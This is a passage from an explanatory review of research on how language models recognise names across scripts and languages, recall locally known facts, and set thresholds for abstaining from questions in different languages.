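The model can first compare the two names at the second one, because each token receives information only from earlier tokens. When the researchers swapped the names, the effect stayed with the second position. The comparison seems to form at the second name in the middle layers, and around layer 18 the result moves to the question mark and then to the answer. Copying the states at both names and the question mark across layers 12 to 17 reversed Qwen's answer for 50% of the pairs in Marathi, 60% in Hindi and 71% in English.

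At the best layer, a state from an English question with Latin names raised the margin in a Marathi question by 6.26, about as much as a state from another Marathi question did (5.97). A state from an English question with Devanagari names raised it by only 0.11. The useful information therefore depends on the script the names are written in and not on the language around them, which the failed-trigger view predicts and the language-specific view does not.

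But part of what Latin spellings supply may be a general push towards answering yes rather than information about the people. The researchers also copied the second name's state from a run about a different person. In Marathi, the right person's state raised the margin by 2.09 more than the wrong person's. In Hindi, the wrong person's state raised it at least as much as the right person's, and in English the difference was too small to be sure of.

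Results from the early layers suggest that the trigger may begin to work for some names and then fade, instead of failing at the start. At layer 3, a Devanagari name on its own was closest to its Latin counterpart about half the time. When names appeared inside the question, 85% of the pairs that Qwen got right in both scripts were well aligned across scripts at this layer, as were 83% of the pairs that it got right only with Latin names. By layer 8, the figures were 91% and 63%.

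An early match may also reflect only the sound of the name. For example, a model might link एलियट to "Eliot" without yet identifying the novelist. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), which studies names from the Mongol world, notes that transliteration can show that two strings are plausible versions of one name, but not that they refer to the same person.

Finally, the researchers built a steering vector from 361 training pairs. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the changes in the second name's state that came from writing one name or the other in Latin letters:

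$$v_\ell = \text{mean}\left(h_\ell^{LD} + h_\ell^{DL} - 2h_\ell^{DD}\right)$$

The letters in the superscript give the scripts of the first and second names, so $h^{LD}$ is the state when the first name is in Latin script and the second is in Devanagari. In Marathi, adding this vector at the second name in layers 12 to 17 raised the share of same-person pairs that Qwen accepted from 6.5% to 33.5%, while Qwen still rejected 98.5% of different-person pairs. In English, the share of same-person pairs accepted rose from 28.3% to 59.0%. The same vector was used for every pair, so it could not have supplied facts about particular people.

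The vector mostly moved the threshold for accepting a pair, rather than helping names in another script trigger the signal. Averaged over the different prompts for each pair, the AUROC hardly changed. Adding a constant to the margin produced a similar result in Marathi and a better one in English. The vector also raised acceptance of Latin pairs in Marathi from 34.0% to 62.9%, slightly widening the gap between the scripts. A vector that made Devanagari names recognisable should have helped them much more than names already in Latin letters.

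These internal results come mainly from Qwen. Patching at the second name had roughly a tenth as much effect in Mistral-Small as in Qwen. In Gemma with Marathi questions, patching at the question mark had more effect than patching at the second name.

### Recognising a name and knowing when to abstain

Judging whether two names refer to the same person is different from finding them familiar. A model might know facts about George Eliot and find the name Mary Anne Evans familiar without having learned that they were the same woman. It might also accept two versions of a stranger's name as a match because they look alike. The question offered Qwen only yes and no, so its "no" doesn't count as abstaining. A model that rejects the pair in Devanagari might still answer a Hindi question about Eliot's novels, or it might decline, and these experiments don't show which.

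Changing the script of a name also changed how familiar the spelling was, since the model has usually seen an attested Latin spelling far more often than the Devanagari one, even for Indian people. If only familiarity with the exact spelling mattered, Qwen should do better in Devanagari on Indian names, which appear in that script more often than other names do. In Marathi, it accepted 9.4% of same-person pairs for people of Indian origin and 8.3% for everyone else. Gopal and colleagues take this as a difficulty for explanations based on the amount of Devanagari text in training. But Qwen's threshold is so high that it rejects over 90% of pairs in both groups, so its answers could easily hide a real difference in recognition. Comparing the margins for the two groups would be more informative.

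## Names known in one language and not in another

Everyone in the study by Gopal and colleagues had a name with an attested spelling in both Devanagari and Latin letters, but many people do not. A Marathi radio presenter may appear in thousands of Marathi articles and almost no English ones. A model that can answer a question about her in Marathi may then fail on the same question in English. Her name is locally known, meaning well documented in one language or region and rarely mentioned in others.

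When a model fails on such a question in English, the fact may be absent from its training data, in which case it should fail in Marathi too. The model may instead have stored the fact but be able to retrieve it only when asked in Marathi. Or it may retrieve the fact in English but express it badly, for instance by spelling a town's name in a way that the scoring rule doesn't accept.

If a familiarity signal tracked what the model can answer, it would be off in both languages when the model lacks a fact, and on in both when the model knows the fact but expresses it badly. The three views differ on facts that the model can retrieve only when prompted in Marathi. On the language-specific view, the signal can be on in Marathi and off in English. On the shared-signal view, it is on in both languages and makes the model more likely to invent an answer in English. On the failed-trigger view, the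 outcome depends on whether the model recognises the presenter's name in Latin letters.

### How benchmarks find locally known facts

ECLeKTic uses facts that appear in only one language's edition of Wikipedia, as in the question about the Rock Basement festival, whose name became "Rock Cellar" in Chinese. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* that this rule restricts the benchmark to rare or culture-specific entities.

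Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, used a looser rule. For each of 31 languages, they sampled paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2016 to 2021. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (of interest to only one town or community) to 5 (known worldwide). A 3 meant that the topic was widely known in one country but not abroad, and the researchers discarded anything rated higher. Native speakers then wrote 500 short-answer questions per language. Their instructions include a sample question about how many medals the Dutch runner Sifan Hassan won between 2018 and 2022, with dates so that the answer cannot change. Hassan is famous well beyond the Netherlands, so a more typical topic would be a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden.

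Neither rule guarantees that English training text lacks the answer. A festival with no English Wikipedia page may still have English press coverage, and MultiLoKo does not exclude topics that have English pages.

Hupkes and Bogoychev measured the "mother tongue effect", the difference between a model's accuracy on questions in their source language and its accuracy on human translations of them into English. They tested 11 models from 2024. For the three best, the effect was 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Of the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered at most 46% correctly in both.

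Judging from its averages, Gemini answered roughly 20% of the questions correctly in both languages, 15% only in the source language and 9% only in English. The 9% counts against the idea that models can recall local facts only in the local language. Weak proficiency in the source language may explain some of it, since the Hindi, Bengali and Urdu questions became considerably easier for models, relative to those from other languages, when asked in English.

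Bad expression also distorted one of the benchmark's results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to have a mother tongue effect of 24 points, four times as large as Gemini's. But in English it kept writing out its reasoning instead of giving a short answer, and the scoring rule accepts only exact matches. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore left Claude out of their comparisons between languages. From the accuracy figures alone, a reader could have concluded that Claude had stored local facts but could not retrieve them when asked in English.

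### Removing names from the Persian training text

Researchers need to know what was in the training data to tell whether a model lacks a fact or has it but cannot retrieve it. Oji and colleagues controlled the training data themselves. They took a small model (572 million parameters) trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code, then trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some of the original data to limit forgetting. Persian uses an Arabic-derived script, so a name written in Persian shares no characters with its English spelling.

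Their test set has 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton. Of these, 386 are about globally prominent subjects and 114 are about subjects with roots in the Persian-speaking world. The researchers trained several versions of the model on different edits of the Persian text. The strictest edit deleted every sentence that contained any listed form of a subject's name, which removed 8.5% of the tokens. A milder edit deleted only sentences that contained both the subject and the answer. Another replaced the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that kept the name but conveyed none of the tested facts. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text at random while keeping every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer.

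To test a model, the researchers inserted five possible answers into a sentence and counted the one to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They chose plausible wrong answers, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

| Persian training text | Persian accuracy, all facts | Facts the model gets right in English | Facts the model gets wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
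| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences deleted | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Sentences with subject and answer deleted | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| All sentences with the subject deleted | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subject kept in neutral sentences | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |

The random deletions did no harm, so the losses elsewhere come from what the researchers deleted, not how much. Deleting sentences that paired a subject with its answer was not enough to stop the model from learning the fact. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the connection from neighbouring sentences.

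The model with no Persian training scores 26%, and this is a fairer baseline than the 20% expected from guessing. After the strictest deletion, the model was right in Persian about 39.9% of the facts that it got right in English, compared with 27.5% for the model without Persian. If it is right 27.5% of the time when it cannot reach a fact, the share of facts $t$ that it does reach is

$$t = \frac{39.9 - 27.5}{100 - 27.5} \approx 0.17$$

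About one in six facts transferred from English to Persian. With the complete Persian text, the same calculation gives 44%, so learning directly from Persian made a much larger difference than transfer did, at least in a model this small.

Even one in six is surprising, because the Persian spellings of these names never appeared in the model's Persian training text. To answer, the model had to connect an unfamiliar string to an entity it had learned about in Latin letters. If models recognised only spellings that appeared often in training, as a strict failed-trigger view holds, there would be no transfer.

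Some of the apparent transfer may be guesswork. If a name sounds French in both scripts, the model can guess Paris and be right both times. Oji and colleagues argue that if some facts were just easier, the model with no Persian training would also do better in Persian on the facts it knows in English, and it hardly does. However, that model cannot read Persian, so it could not have used the sound of a Persian spelling as a clue. The plausible wrong answers make guessing less of a problem but don't rule it out.

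### How English frequency limits transfer

After the strictest deletion, facts about names that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text transferred at close to the baseline rate. For names with 100,000 to 10 million appearances, the model answered correctly in Persian on about 46% to 51% of the facts it knew in English. Frequency in English did not fully make up for the missing Persian sentences, though. For names with 1 million to 10 million appearances, accuracy was 51% without those sentences and 82% with them.

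Oji and colleagues also grouped names by how often they appeared in the original Persian text. For names that appeared 100,000 to 1 million times, accuracy was 49% after the deletion and 73% with the complete text. They conclude that transfer accounts for most of the performance and direct learning adds 24 points. This overstates transfer, because a model with no Persian at all gets about 27%. If the baseline is similar for these names, transfer contributes roughly 22 points, slightly less than direct learning.

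The facts about Persian-related subjects look like the best test of locally known names. The median Persian-related subject appeared about 40,000 times in the Persian text but 284 times in the English text, where the median globally prominent subject appeared 196,000 times. After the deletion, the model's accuracy in Persian was 25.0% on the Persian-related facts it got right in English and 41.5% on the other facts.

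This result does not show that knowledge of Persian poets fails to transfer from English to Persian, because the model had almost no such knowledge in English to begin with. It got only 21.1% of the Persian-related facts right in English, about what guessing among five options would produce. That is about 24 facts, most of them probably lucky guesses, and the 25.0% figure represents only six of them. For locally known names, the more relevant experiment would test whether the model can recall in English facts it learned from Persian.

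The neutral sentences are the most relevant to familiarity signals because they gave the model many encounters with a name in Persian but no useful facts about it. Accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 32.4% when the name never appeared. One explanation Oji and colleagues offer is that the model built a shallow Persian representation of each name that weakened what it had learned from English. The finding is fragile, because the order reversed when they phrased the test as questions and answers. Still, a familiarity signal would wrongly encourage an answer if a name seemed familiar but the model could recall no facts about it. Nobody appears to have looked for the signal in these models, although they are public.

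### Popularity in one language and across languages

Piratla and colleagues found little relation between the number of languages that mention an entity online and the number in which models answer correctly. This seems to contradict the Persian experiment, but Oji and colleagues measured popularity differently, by counting mentions in one language. By their measure, a film star with 200,000 mentions in English and none elsewhere is far more popular than a minor treaty with 20 mentions in each of 30 languages, but the treaty is far more popular by the number of languages.

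It is plausible that a model needs many mentions in one language to learn a fact well and benefits little from a few scattered mentions in others, in which case both findings would hold. The two studies also measure different outcomes. The Persian experiment measures accuracy in a language from which the researchers had deleted the name, while Piratla and colleagues count every language in which a model is right, however it learned the fact.

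The choice of questions also affects how well a measure can predict. ECLeKTic excludes facts that appear in several editions of Wikipedia, so most of its entities are probably mentioned in few languages. A measure that hardly varies cannot predict much, even if it would predict well across all entities. By contrast, the English frequencies in the Persian experiment range from under 100 to over a million.

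Hupkes and Bogoychev split the MultiLoKo benchmark in half by how often the Wikipedia page behind each question was visited. Average accuracy was 24% on the more popular half and 21% on the less popular half. The mother tongue effect, which is the gain from asking a question in its source language instead of English, averaged 1.6 points in both halves, so popularity had no visible effect on how much the source language helped. However, that average combines models that did better in English with models that did worse, so it could hide opposite trends.

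### Separating proficiency from local knowledge

A model may access facts about Indian culture more easily in Hindi than in English but still answer questions about them less accurately in Hindi, because its Hindi is weaker overall. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *The Masked Advantage*, using about 80 models and 13 locales. Each locale pairs a language with its associated region, and the languages range from French and Chinese to Nepali and Telugu.

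They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, each in English and in the local language. The general questions, from a translated exam benchmark, require no local knowledge. The cultural questions come from local exams and benchmarks, and native speakers checked that they depend on local knowledge. Because the two sets may differ in difficulty, Zhang and colleagues modelled the chance of a right answer as

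$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of the question, which they assume is the same in both languages, and $\theta$ is the model's ability on one set of questions in one language. They then computed three gaps:

$$\text{GlobalGap} = \theta_{\text{general, local}} - \theta_{\text{general, English}}$$

$$\text{LocalGap} = \theta_{\text{cultural, local}} - \theta_{\text{cultural, English}}$$

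$$\text{KnowledgeGap} = \text{LocalGap} - \text{GlobalGap}$$

GlobalGap measures proficiency in the local language relative to English. LocalGap combines this proficiency with access to local knowledge. Subtracting GlobalGap from LocalGap, a difference-in-differences design, is meant to isolate that access.

If all questions in a set are equally hard, a difference in ability equals a difference in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is accuracy.

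| Questions | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Hindi | Log-odds in English | Log-odds in Hindi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% | 60% | 1.39 | 0.41 | −0.98 |
| Cultural | 50% | 45% | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

KnowledgeGap is $-0.20 - (-0.98) = 0.78$. If Hindi had put the model at the same disadvantage on cultural questions as on general ones, its accuracy on the cultural questions would have been about 27%. It was 45%, so something about those questions made up for most of the disadvantage.

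Among the models Zhang and colleagues highlight, GlobalGap averaged −0.79, in favour of English. LocalGap was mixed, but averaged +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-locale combinations. GlobalGap was closer to zero for better-resourced languages, going from −1.22 for Telugu and Nepali to −0.54 for a group that includes Chinese and French, while KnowledgeGap showed no clear trend. The researchers conclude that models often have the local knowledge but weak language proficiency hides it.

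The 98% result is less convincing than it looks. Translators put the general questions from English into the local languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions from the local languages into English. Any loss in translation therefore lowers measured ability in the local languages on the general questions and in English on the cultural ones, and both effects raise KnowledgeGap. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the cultural translations and kept only the good ones, but even a faithful translation can be harder for a model to recognise than the wording in which a fact usually appears.

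Guessing can also produce a positive KnowledgeGap, because the formula assumes accuracy can fall to zero, while a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Suppose a model knows 80% of the general answers in English and 60% in Hindi. It knows 30% of the cultural answers in English and 14% in Hindi, which is the same drop in log-odds. Guessing raises the four accuracies to 85%, 70%, 47.5% and 35.5%. The log-odds gap between Hindi and English is then −0.89 for general questions and −0.50 for cultural ones, so KnowledgeGap is about +0.4, even though local knowledge is no easier to reach from Hindi.

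The positive LocalGaps are more reliable, because guessing can shrink a gap but not reverse it. The average LocalGap was +1.07 for Chinese models on Chinese questions and +0.82 for two models from the United Arab Emirates on Arabic ones. In most locales, the proprietary models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answered cultural questions better in the local language.

### Widely documented and locally documented facts

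*INCLUDE-2.0* avoids the problem of translation in opposite directions, since all its questions start in their original language. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from exams and similar sources in 91 languages and 86 countries. GPT-5.5 translated them into English and sorted them into four types:

- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics.
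- Region-conditional questions have answers that depend on the place, such as a speed limit.
- Region-anchored questions concern widely documented facts about a region, such as a major war.
- Region-embedded questions concern facts found mainly in local sources, such as the name of a traditional instrument or the life of a minor historical figure.

On a sample of 100 questions, the labels matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time.

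Every model was less accurate on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. Even the four commercial models dropped by an average of 14.5 points in the original language, from 83.8% on region-anchored questions to 69.3% on region-embedded ones. A model's accuracy on famous facts about a country is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on local ones.

The original language also helped more with local facts. The table gives accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English, in percentage points:

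| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.2 | +2.1 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | −7.3 | −9.9 | −2.0 |

Subtracting the first column from the last gives a rough version of KnowledgeGap. It is between 5 and 8 points for all six models, including Qwen, which does better in English on every type of question. For region-anchored facts, the same subtraction gives less than one point either way for the four commercial models. Beyond the effect of general proficiency, the original language therefore seems to help only with facts that English sources rarely mention.

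This is the best evidence in these studies that a model has stored some facts that it recalls more easily in the language they come from. Translation problems could also explain the result, because the name of a folk instrument is harder to translate into English than an equation, and nobody checked all of GPT-5.5's translations.

Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that models lack. On 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, a group of 23 models did no better than chance in both languages. The share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. The most plausible explanation, as the researchers suggest, is that the models don't know these facts, but in about half of the Ghanaian cases the models did significantly worse than chance. A tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key could produce that result, but ignorance alone would not.

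### When abstaining in English is correct

A model might reliably answer a question about a politician in Hindi but abstain when asked the same question in English. If it cannot retrieve the fact from English, abstaining is correct, and a familiarity signal that stays off in English is working correctly. Otherwise, abstaining is an error caused by the signal or the threshold.

Accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose two models each know 100 facts in Hindi, answer 40 of them correctly in English and abstain on the other 60. If they had tried to answer those 60, the first model would have got them all wrong and the second would have got 45 right. Both score 40% in English, but only the second abstained on questions it could have answered correctly. None of these benchmarks would reveal the difference, because they either require the model to choose an option or count an abstention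 as a wrong answer.

A study of familiarity signals needs to label which facts a model can reach from each language, rather than where those facts are documented. It also needs to label recognition of a name separately from knowledge of a particular fact. A model may have learned from English text that a politician exists and which party she belongs to, but about her early career only from Hindi text. When the model is asked about her in English, a single signal for her name cannot be right about both her party and her early career. If the signal is on, the model is more likely to invent an early career, much as recognising Andrej Karpathy's name led Claude to credit him with a paper he did not write.

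Whether a fact counts as reachable also depends on how the question is worded. Piratla and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by restoring the source-language name, so a fact may be reachable under only one spelling of a name. Abstaining may still be the best available response to someone who typed a different spelling. If a model would answer correctly in four out of ten attempts in English, whether it should abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

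## Whether the threshold for abstaining differs by language

A model might answer questions about a politician in English but abstain on the same questions in Hindi. Its familiarity signal for her may be weaker in Hindi, or the signal may be just as strong but the threshold for answering higher. Either would look like a separate Hindi signal to someone who saw only the abstentions.

A difference in threshold cannot explain every apparent difference between languages. The detectors that Datta and colleagues trained on English ranked Hindi answers poorly, which no change of cut-off could fix. But thresholds can matter a great deal for names, since adding one constant to Qwen's margins corrected most of its identity judgments in Devanagari.

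A study can compare abstention thresholds between languages only if it measures both how often a model abstains when it should and how often it abstains when it should not, and few studies do.

### A hint that the premise may be false

Xiao and colleagues asked two Qwen2.5 models false-premise questions in eight languages, with and without a hint that the premise might be false. The table shows the percentage of questions each model handled correctly in six of those languages. The "shift" column gives the difference between the smaller model's scores with and without the hint, after converting both with the function $z$ from signal detection theory.

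| Language | 7B, no hint | 7B, hint | Shift | 72B, no hint | 72B, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 19.7% | 44.2% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Thai | 19.7% | 32.7% | 0.40 | 55.1% | 67.4% |
| English | 30.6% | 41.5% | 0.29 | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Chinese | 36.1% | 45.6% | 0.25 | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Khmer | 8.2% | 11.6% | 0.20 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Lao | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.42 | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The hint raises the smaller model's score by many percentage points in Vietnamese and very few in Lao, partly because the Lao score starts so close to zero that even a large change in threshold would barely raise it. If the hint only lowered the threshold for objecting, a shift as big as the Vietnamese one would have taken Lao from 0.7% to about 4%. The actual Lao shift is similar to the Thai one and larger than the English one, but it is very uncertain because the percentages imply a test of 147 questions,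 on which Lao went from one correct response to three.

The hint's effect also does not seem to be fixed for each language. Vietnamese gained the most of the eight languages in the smaller model and the least in the larger one.

The hint may have raised scores by making the models object more often to every question, rather than by helping them use information about false premises that they had been underusing. The test can't separate these explanations because every question in it had a false premise. Suppose that in Vietnamese the smaller model wrongly objected to 2% of true-premise questions without the hint. If that rate rose to 9% with the hint, the whole gain would come from a lower threshold, whereas if it stayed at 2%, the whole gain would come from better discrimination. This comparison is missing, but the dataset's matching true-premise questions would make it easy to run.

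A comparison of abstention thresholds across languages would have to use answerable questions built on the same templates as the false-premise questions. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a benchmark of geographical questions, Qwen3.5-27B declined 13.6% of these matched questions but only 1.9% of answerable questions overall. The overall figure would make the model look much more selective than it is.

### Unsolvable problems in English, French and Greek

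Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, measured both kinds of abstention, but on mathematics problems rather than names. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, each of which lacks a necessary fact or contradicts itself. One contradictory variant gives a town 1,000 residents and then refers to "each of the 900 residents". Claude Sonnet 5 translated the problems from English into French and Greek.

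The study tested Gemma 4 31B, two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Llama variants, one adapted to French and one to Greek. The models were asked for a solution in a standard prompt, and an "aware" prompt also allowed them to declare the problem unsolvable.

A linear probe trained on the models' internal representations of all the available languages together was never significantly worse than separate probes for each language, and was often better. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that models represent solvability in a largely universal way. The improvement from pooling is some evidence for this, since Greek examples would not otherwise help a probe in English. But, as with the pooled SeaRefuse questions, a pooled probe could work without a shared direction.

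The probes separated solvable from unsolvable problems best in English. The lead over Greek was statistically significant in four of the five models tested in Greek. It was largest in the model adapted to Greek, at 7.9 points of AUROC.

With the aware prompt, the French-adapted model abstained most in French and the Greek-adapted model most in Greek. Both rejected more unsolvable problems in their target language, but also more solvable ones. The researchers interpret this as a lower threshold for abstaining, which would have this effect. However, the probe results suggest that the Greek-adapted model also has weaker evidence in Greek, which could explain some of its rejections of solvable problems.

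A simple difference in threshold doesn't explain the Qwen models' results. With the standard prompt, the models looked better in Greek than in English, correctly abstaining more often and wrongly abstaining less often, which a change of threshold alone could not produce. With the aware prompt, they looked better in English, recognising unsolvable problems about as often as in French and Greek but wrongly rejecting fewer solvable ones.

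The same instruction can also have different effects in two languages. The researchers measured how often a model's written verdict agreed with the probe's. On unsolvable problems, the aware prompt raised agreement in the Greek-adapted model from 27% to 56% in Greek, but only from 38% to 41% in English. If the probe is usually right, agreement on these problems is close to the abstention rate, so the prompt's permission to abstain probably lowered the threshold much more in Greek.

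This also weakens the paper's main claim, that models are less faithful to their internal beliefs in English. About 78% of the problems are unsolvable, so a model that abstains more will generally look more faithful. Over all problems and both prompts, only the smaller Qwen model was significantly less faithful in English, and Llama 3.1 8B was significantly more faithful.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to names. A model can find the flaw in an unsolvable problem in the text itself, but when asked about an obscure singer, it has to check whether it can recall anything about her. It could therefore readily identify unsolvable problems written in Greek but still seldom say that it doesn't know a Greek singer.

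### One cut-off for 51 languages

In these experiments, the threshold for abstaining is internal to the model, so nobody can observe it. Some commercial systems return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question, which lets a developer set a threshold, act on answers above it and send the rest to a person.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested three such systems, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, with a cut-off of 0.9. Each system had to identify which of 59 things a user wanted from a voice assistant, for 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages. OpenAI's model chose the right option for "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but gave it probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English request cleared the cut-off.

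When a system understood a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version cleared the cut-off 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. Awkward translation does not seem to be the cause. When native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests and people translated them into English, the English versions still did better by 25 to 33 points.

The cut-off was identical in every language, so the scores must differ between languages. If every Swahili score were lower by the same amount, a separate cut-off for Swahili would solve the problem. Yao and colleagues therefore fitted a cut-off for each language so that about 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. The systems' acceptance rate was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

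Lower accuracy outside English could produce much the same gap, even without worse discrimination. Microsoft's system was right on 88% of English requests and 80% of those in the average other language. Suppose that its scores separate right from wrong answers equally well in both, with a $d'$ of 2. To keep errors at 5% of accepted answers, it could accept 88% of requests in English but only 73% in the other language, because more of its answers there are wrong. The gap would be 15 points, compared with the 18 that Yao and colleagues measured.

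*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) measured discrimination directly and found it only slightly worse outside English. The AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 88.9% in English and 86.7% on average. In the Tamil comparison, it fell from 89.5% to 85.3%. A cut-off that made 95% of accepted answers right in English made only 90% right in Tamil. Separate cut-offs, fitted to 500 labelled examples per language, brought the average back to 94.9%. But to reach 95% in every language, the models had to decline far more questions, answering 85% in English, 73% overall and 60% in Tamil.

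So confidence scores differ between languages in both level and discrimination, though the difference in discrimination is fairly small. Neither study tests whether a model recognises a name, and an unrecognised spelling could reduce discrimination much more.

### Directions for abstaining

The threshold could differ by language if the model has a general tendency to abstain that is stronger in some languages. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for a general tendency across three reasons for abstaining: the model lacks the knowledge, the question is ambiguous, or the request is harmful.

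To isolate lack of knowledge, they took real questions and changed only the name. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" became "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", about a book that does not exist. They averaged the model's internal states at the last token over 64 questions of each kind and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{fictional}} - \bar{x}_{\text{real}}$$

Because the rest of the sentence is the same, $r$ should mostly reflect the name. Steering with $r$ had more effect than steering with a direction computed from two unrelated collections of real and fictional questions, which also differ in style and topic.

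In Qwen3-4B, adding $r$ in some middle layers made the model abstain more on both fictional and real names. Subtracting it made the model abstain less on fictional names. Moving the threshold would have these effects, which resemble those Gopal and colleagues found when they steered Qwen's identity judgments. Random vectors had no clear effect.

The other directions also influenced abstention about names. For example, Qwen abstained when asked who played Susie Trenton, a character who does not exist. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, Qwen invented an actress called Emily Lacey. The ambiguity direction also affected abstention about fictional names but did not affect refusals of harmful requests.

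The directions overlap only slightly. Where steering worked best, the directions for lack of knowledge and harm had a cosine of 0.19, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The other two pairs had cosines of 0.16 and 0.09. Random directions in this model have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is probably real, but most of each direction is specific to one reason. Itai and colleagues cite a study of three other models in which the directions for lack of knowledge and harm shared a dominant component, so the amount of overlap may vary.

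If a model has a common component for abstaining, training that makes it more cautious about harmful requests in Hindi might also make it decline more factual questions in Hindi, even if its familiarity signal were the same as in English. This is speculation, because Itai and colleagues tested for the directions only in English.

### Checking an answer in several languages

Two remedies use a model's answers in other languages to decide whether it should abstain. The first is the subject of Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, short for Multilingual Knowledge Abstention. It works on multiple-choice questions in four steps:

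1. A translation system converts the question into six other languages.
2. The model answers in each language, and the system translates the answers back.
3. The method selects the answer most similar to all the others.
4. It measures how closely the others agree with that answer and abstains if the agreement is below a cut-off.

Duwal tested five models on 200 exam questions in each of six languages. The table compares the best model without the method to the best model with it.

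| Language | Best without MKA | Best with MKA | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5% | 42.0% | +71.2% |
| Indonesian | 43.5% | 52.8% | +21.4% |
| Swahili | 28.5% | 34.2% | +20.1% |
| English | 62.0% | 71.6% | +15.5% |
| Japanese | 51.5% | 45.5% | −11.6% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 29.4% | −24.6% |

Duwal attributes the loss in Yoruba to poor machine translation. The gains are smaller than they look, because the two columns measure different things. The first is ordinary accuracy, while the second also gives credit for declining a question that the model would have got wrong:

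$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{right answers} + \text{wrong answers avoided}}{\text{all questions}} \times \text{share answered}$$

With MKA, Gemma 2 27B had the highest score of any model in Bengali, 42%. Without MKA, its accuracy was 15.5%, and abstaining at random on 39% of the questions would have raised its score to 26%. The score with MKA is well above that, but Duwal chose each model's cut-off using the same runs that produced the reported results.

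The baselines are also suspiciously low. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, but Gemma 2 9B scored 10.5% in Bengali. The scoring rule compares the wording of an answer with the reference, so it may have marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form.

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, have the model review its own answer instead. It first judges three times whether the answer is true. Then, in each of several related languages, it writes three reviews of the answer and makes a judgment based on each review. Some of the reviews are wrong, so the method decides whether to use them by comparing two quantities:

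$$\text{direct effect} = \text{JSD}(\text{judgments without reviews},\ \text{coin toss})$$

$$\text{indirect effect}_i = \text{JSD}(\text{judgments with reviews in language } i,\ \text{judgments without reviews})$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the direct effect is at least as large as the indirect effect in every language, the method ignores the reviews and takes the majority of the three original judgments. Otherwise, it takes the majority of all the judgments based on reviews. It abstains if the majority judgment is that the answer is false.

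Across three models and two benchmarks, the multilingual version made the most accurate decisions about abstaining in four of six comparisons. With GPT-4o, its decisions were right 73.8% of the time on exam questions and 75.4% on commonsense questions, compared with 72.5% and 73.0% for multilingual reviews without the causal comparison. On the exam questions, the multilingual version averaged 78.8% in four high- and medium-resource languages and 68.7% in four low-resource ones.

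The causal comparison probably does not filter out bad reviews. With only three attempts, the formulas exclude the reviews only when the majority in every language already agrees with the original judgment. A vote over the reviews would then give the same result, so the comparison should never change the decision. The ablation partly supports this. On commonsense questions, voting over the reviews alone gave almost identical scores in seven of eight languages for ChatGPT and six of eight for Aya-13B. On exam questions, it did about 2 points worse on average, which is consistent with the formulas only if some judgments were neither true nor false.

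The accuracy measure also makes languages hard to compare. A method that always abstained would be right whenever the model's answer was wrong, so it would score highest in the languages the model knows least. When GPT-4o abstained according to its stated confidence, it scored 20.8% in Chinese and 53.1% in Kannada on the exam questions, which is the pattern we would expect if it almost always abstained.

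### When several languages share an error

Both remedies work only if agreement between languages makes an answer more likely to be true. Agreement is stronger evidence when the model makes different mistakes in different languages.

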